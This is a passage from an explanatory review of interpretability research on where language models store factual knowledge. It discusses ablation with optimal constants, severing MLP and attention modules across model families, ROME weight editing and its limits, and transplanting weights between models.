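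The least harmful constant, which Li and Janson used, avoids the need to choose a value by hand. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes how to find it. Write $\mathbf{u}$ for the module's output. The search starts from the average of $\mathbf{u}$ over the task data $\mathcal{D}$ and uses gradient descent to find the vector $\mathbf{a}$ that minimises the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on that data:

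$$\mathbf{a}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{a}}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{D}, do(\mathbf{u}=\mathbf{a}))$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the model, and $do(\mathbf{u}=\mathbf{a})$ means that the module outputs $\mathbf{a}$ whatever its input. The search runs for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate validation data hasn't improved for 150 steps. In the example above, the best constant is 5, the same as the average.

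If a model does badly even when the best constant replaces a module's output, it needs the part of that output that varies between prompts. For a severed graph, the experimenter would probably have to fit the constants for all the frozen MLP modules jointly, since constants that work well individually may not work well together.

The choice of value can reverse a conclusion. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined published circuits, which are sets of components that supposedly perform a task by themselves. To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. For the name task circuit, the original figure was 87% of the logit difference, but it rose to nearly 150% when the experimenters disabled the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads.

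Another of the circuits, which lets Pythia-2.8B identify which of three sports a named athlete plays, is closer to factual recall. The circuit seemed to work when the experimenters replaced all activations outside it with averages, but its accuracy fell to zero when they used activations from other athletes' prompts instead. Replacing the whole model's activations with averages gives 33% accuracy, the same as guessing, whereas another athlete's activations push the model towards that athlete's sport.

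Disabling the circuit itself destroyed performance with both kinds of replacement. So only the claim that the model needs these components held up, not the claim that they are enough by themselves. Severing tests whether the model needs its MLP modules, which is the more robust kind of claim in this example, but the size of the gap could still change a lot with the replacement value.

### Newer models, where the tests disagree

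In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) severed modules in models much newer than those from 2023 and earlier. They compared three tests at the last subject token in 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly completed CounterFact prompts.

Restoring the outputs of early MLP modules had a large effect in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring the outputs of early attention modules also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues then severed the layers where the effect of each kind of module was most concentrated and measured how much of the average indirect effect disappeared.

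| Model | Loss with MLP severed | Loss with attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | about 0% |

The 2022 MLP result therefore holds in all four models. The 31% for attention in GPT-2 XL is surprising because Meng and colleagues reported no similar gap there.

In the last test, Choe and colleagues set module outputs to zero in five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens were close in meaning to words associated with the subject. In the two Qwen-based models, zeroing early attention caused a large drop in this count, even though severing attention had done almost nothing. They conclude that zeroing is the more reliable test and that severing doesn't suppress attention enough, perhaps because information can bypass a blocked attention module.

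The two tests may detect different jobs. Severing attention usually doesn't stop the model from gathering the pieces of the name, as in the toy model with the three-piece name, but zeroing the earliest attention modules does. If early attention in Qwen assembles the name and MLP modules then recall the fact, both results follow. This explanation would fail if a test with one-token subjects showed that zeroing early attention did as much damage. Choe and colleagues also list how models split subjects into tokens as a possible cause of the difference between families, but they leave the cause open.

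Zeroing may also exaggerate the role of attention by removing its usual output, as in the example with Seattle and Paris. The difference also doesn't follow model families neatly. LLaMA-3.2-3B was sensitive to early attention too, and the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were inconsistent.

### Editing as evidence of storage

An MLP module could be necessary for recall without storing the fact in its weights. It might, for example, only transform information retrieved by another module. Meng and colleagues tested for storage by editing the weights of a single MLP module with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

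ROME treats the module's second weight matrix, $W$, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters this matrix at the last subject token, averaged over texts that place different short passages before the subject. A gradient search finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new object, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME then changes the matrix:

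$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the update disturbs other memories as little as possible. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

Meng and colleagues tested this on 10,000 statements from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% of the time afterwards. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited statement is weak evidence about where the model stores a fact. Their stronger evidence comes from CounterFact, where ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without changing answers about other subjects. The other methods they tested achieved only one of these results.

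Even a clean edit doesn't prove that the edited module originally stored the fact. In the three-layer toy model, the layer 2 MLP module adds the city and the layer 1 MLP module does nothing. If an edit makes the layer 1 module output (0, −1) for this subject, that output cancels the city that layer 2 adds. The score falls from 1 to 0, so the edit has erased the fact, although the layer 1 module played no part in recalling it.

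*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether tracing an individual fact shows which layers to edit. The study traced 652 facts that GPT-J gets right, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP modules at a time. For many facts, the effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to insert a false object at each of nine layers and calculated a rewrite score, which is the gain in the false object's probability as a share of the largest possible gain.

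If tracing finds the best place to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score. The tracing effect by itself explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

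ROME's average score was close to the ceiling, at 99% for layer 6 and above 96% for every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the others. That leaves tracing little to explain. But the study also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, on tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variance (58.5% on average), yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

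That largest addition came from a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit must make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with other measures of success, and when the experimenters located facts by setting representations to zero.

According to the study, causal tracing shows where the model carries factual information during a run, whereas editing requires a place where a change can override that information. The study therefore doesn't conclude that tracing is wrong. Many layers might be able to store a fact even though only some of them do, and the toy edit in layer 1 is an extreme case of this. The same distinction means that a successful edit can't confirm a tracing result either.

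The study used ordinary tracing, so it doesn't show whether the gap in the severed graph would predict editing success any better. Repeating the analysis with each fact's gap as the predictor could test this, and using an editing method whose scores vary more than ROME's would make the test fairer.

### Patterns that change with the prompt

The contrast between early MLP modules and late attention modules doesn't hold for grammatical agreement, and it isn't reliable for facts either. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, many traces of individual facts don't show two distinct sites.

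The same study tested whether ROME's edits extend to reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". ROME succeeded on 96–100% of the edited statements but scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms. The study concludes that MLP modules store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

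These failures are evidence against calling the edited content "knowledge", but weaker evidence against the claim about location. ROME ties its new value to a key taken from the last token of "Canada". Prompts that begin with "Rome" or contain "tooth pain" produce different keys. If the model looks up facts at the subject, as Meng and colleagues propose, we should not expect an edit for one subject to appear under another.

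### Swapping weights instead of activations

The most direct test of storage would be to move the weights themselves. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for instruction following in *Weight Patching*. They took pairs of models with the same architecture, a base model and one trained further to follow instructions. They copied the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model, then ran the base model on the same prompt.

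To score each component, they first found the direction in the trained model's internal state that distinguishes prompts with an instruction from prompts without one. They then measured the difference between the two models along this direction. A component's score is the share of that difference that transplanting its weights recovers. For comparison, they also copied the component's activation instead of its weights.

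In Llama-3.2-3B, on the instruction to write English text in capitals, the method based on activations selected mainly attention heads and neurons in the middle layers, while the method based on weights selected mainly neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads found through activations badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Disabling the neurons found through weights did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues suggest that the early neurons carry the trained behaviour and that the middle heads collect and pass on their signals.

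Severing intervenes on activations, so it could fail to distinguish these two roles in the same way. A frozen MLP module stops contributing whether its own weights store the fact or it only processes what an earlier module supplied.

Weight patching has not yet resolved the question for facts. It needs two models that differ in the facts they can recall, and no version of GPT-2 XL lacks only the location of the Space Needle. An experimenter could train a copy on invented facts, transplant its MLP weights into the original layer by layer, and compare the result with the severed gap for the same facts. But facts added late in training might be stored in different places from those learned at the start.

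The method would also have to change to test the heads that Geva and colleagues found. For attention heads, Sun and colleagues copied only the query and output weights, because several heads can share the same key and value weights. In Geva and colleagues' analysis, the mapping from subject to answer depends on the value and output weights together, so copying the output weights without the value weights could miss it.
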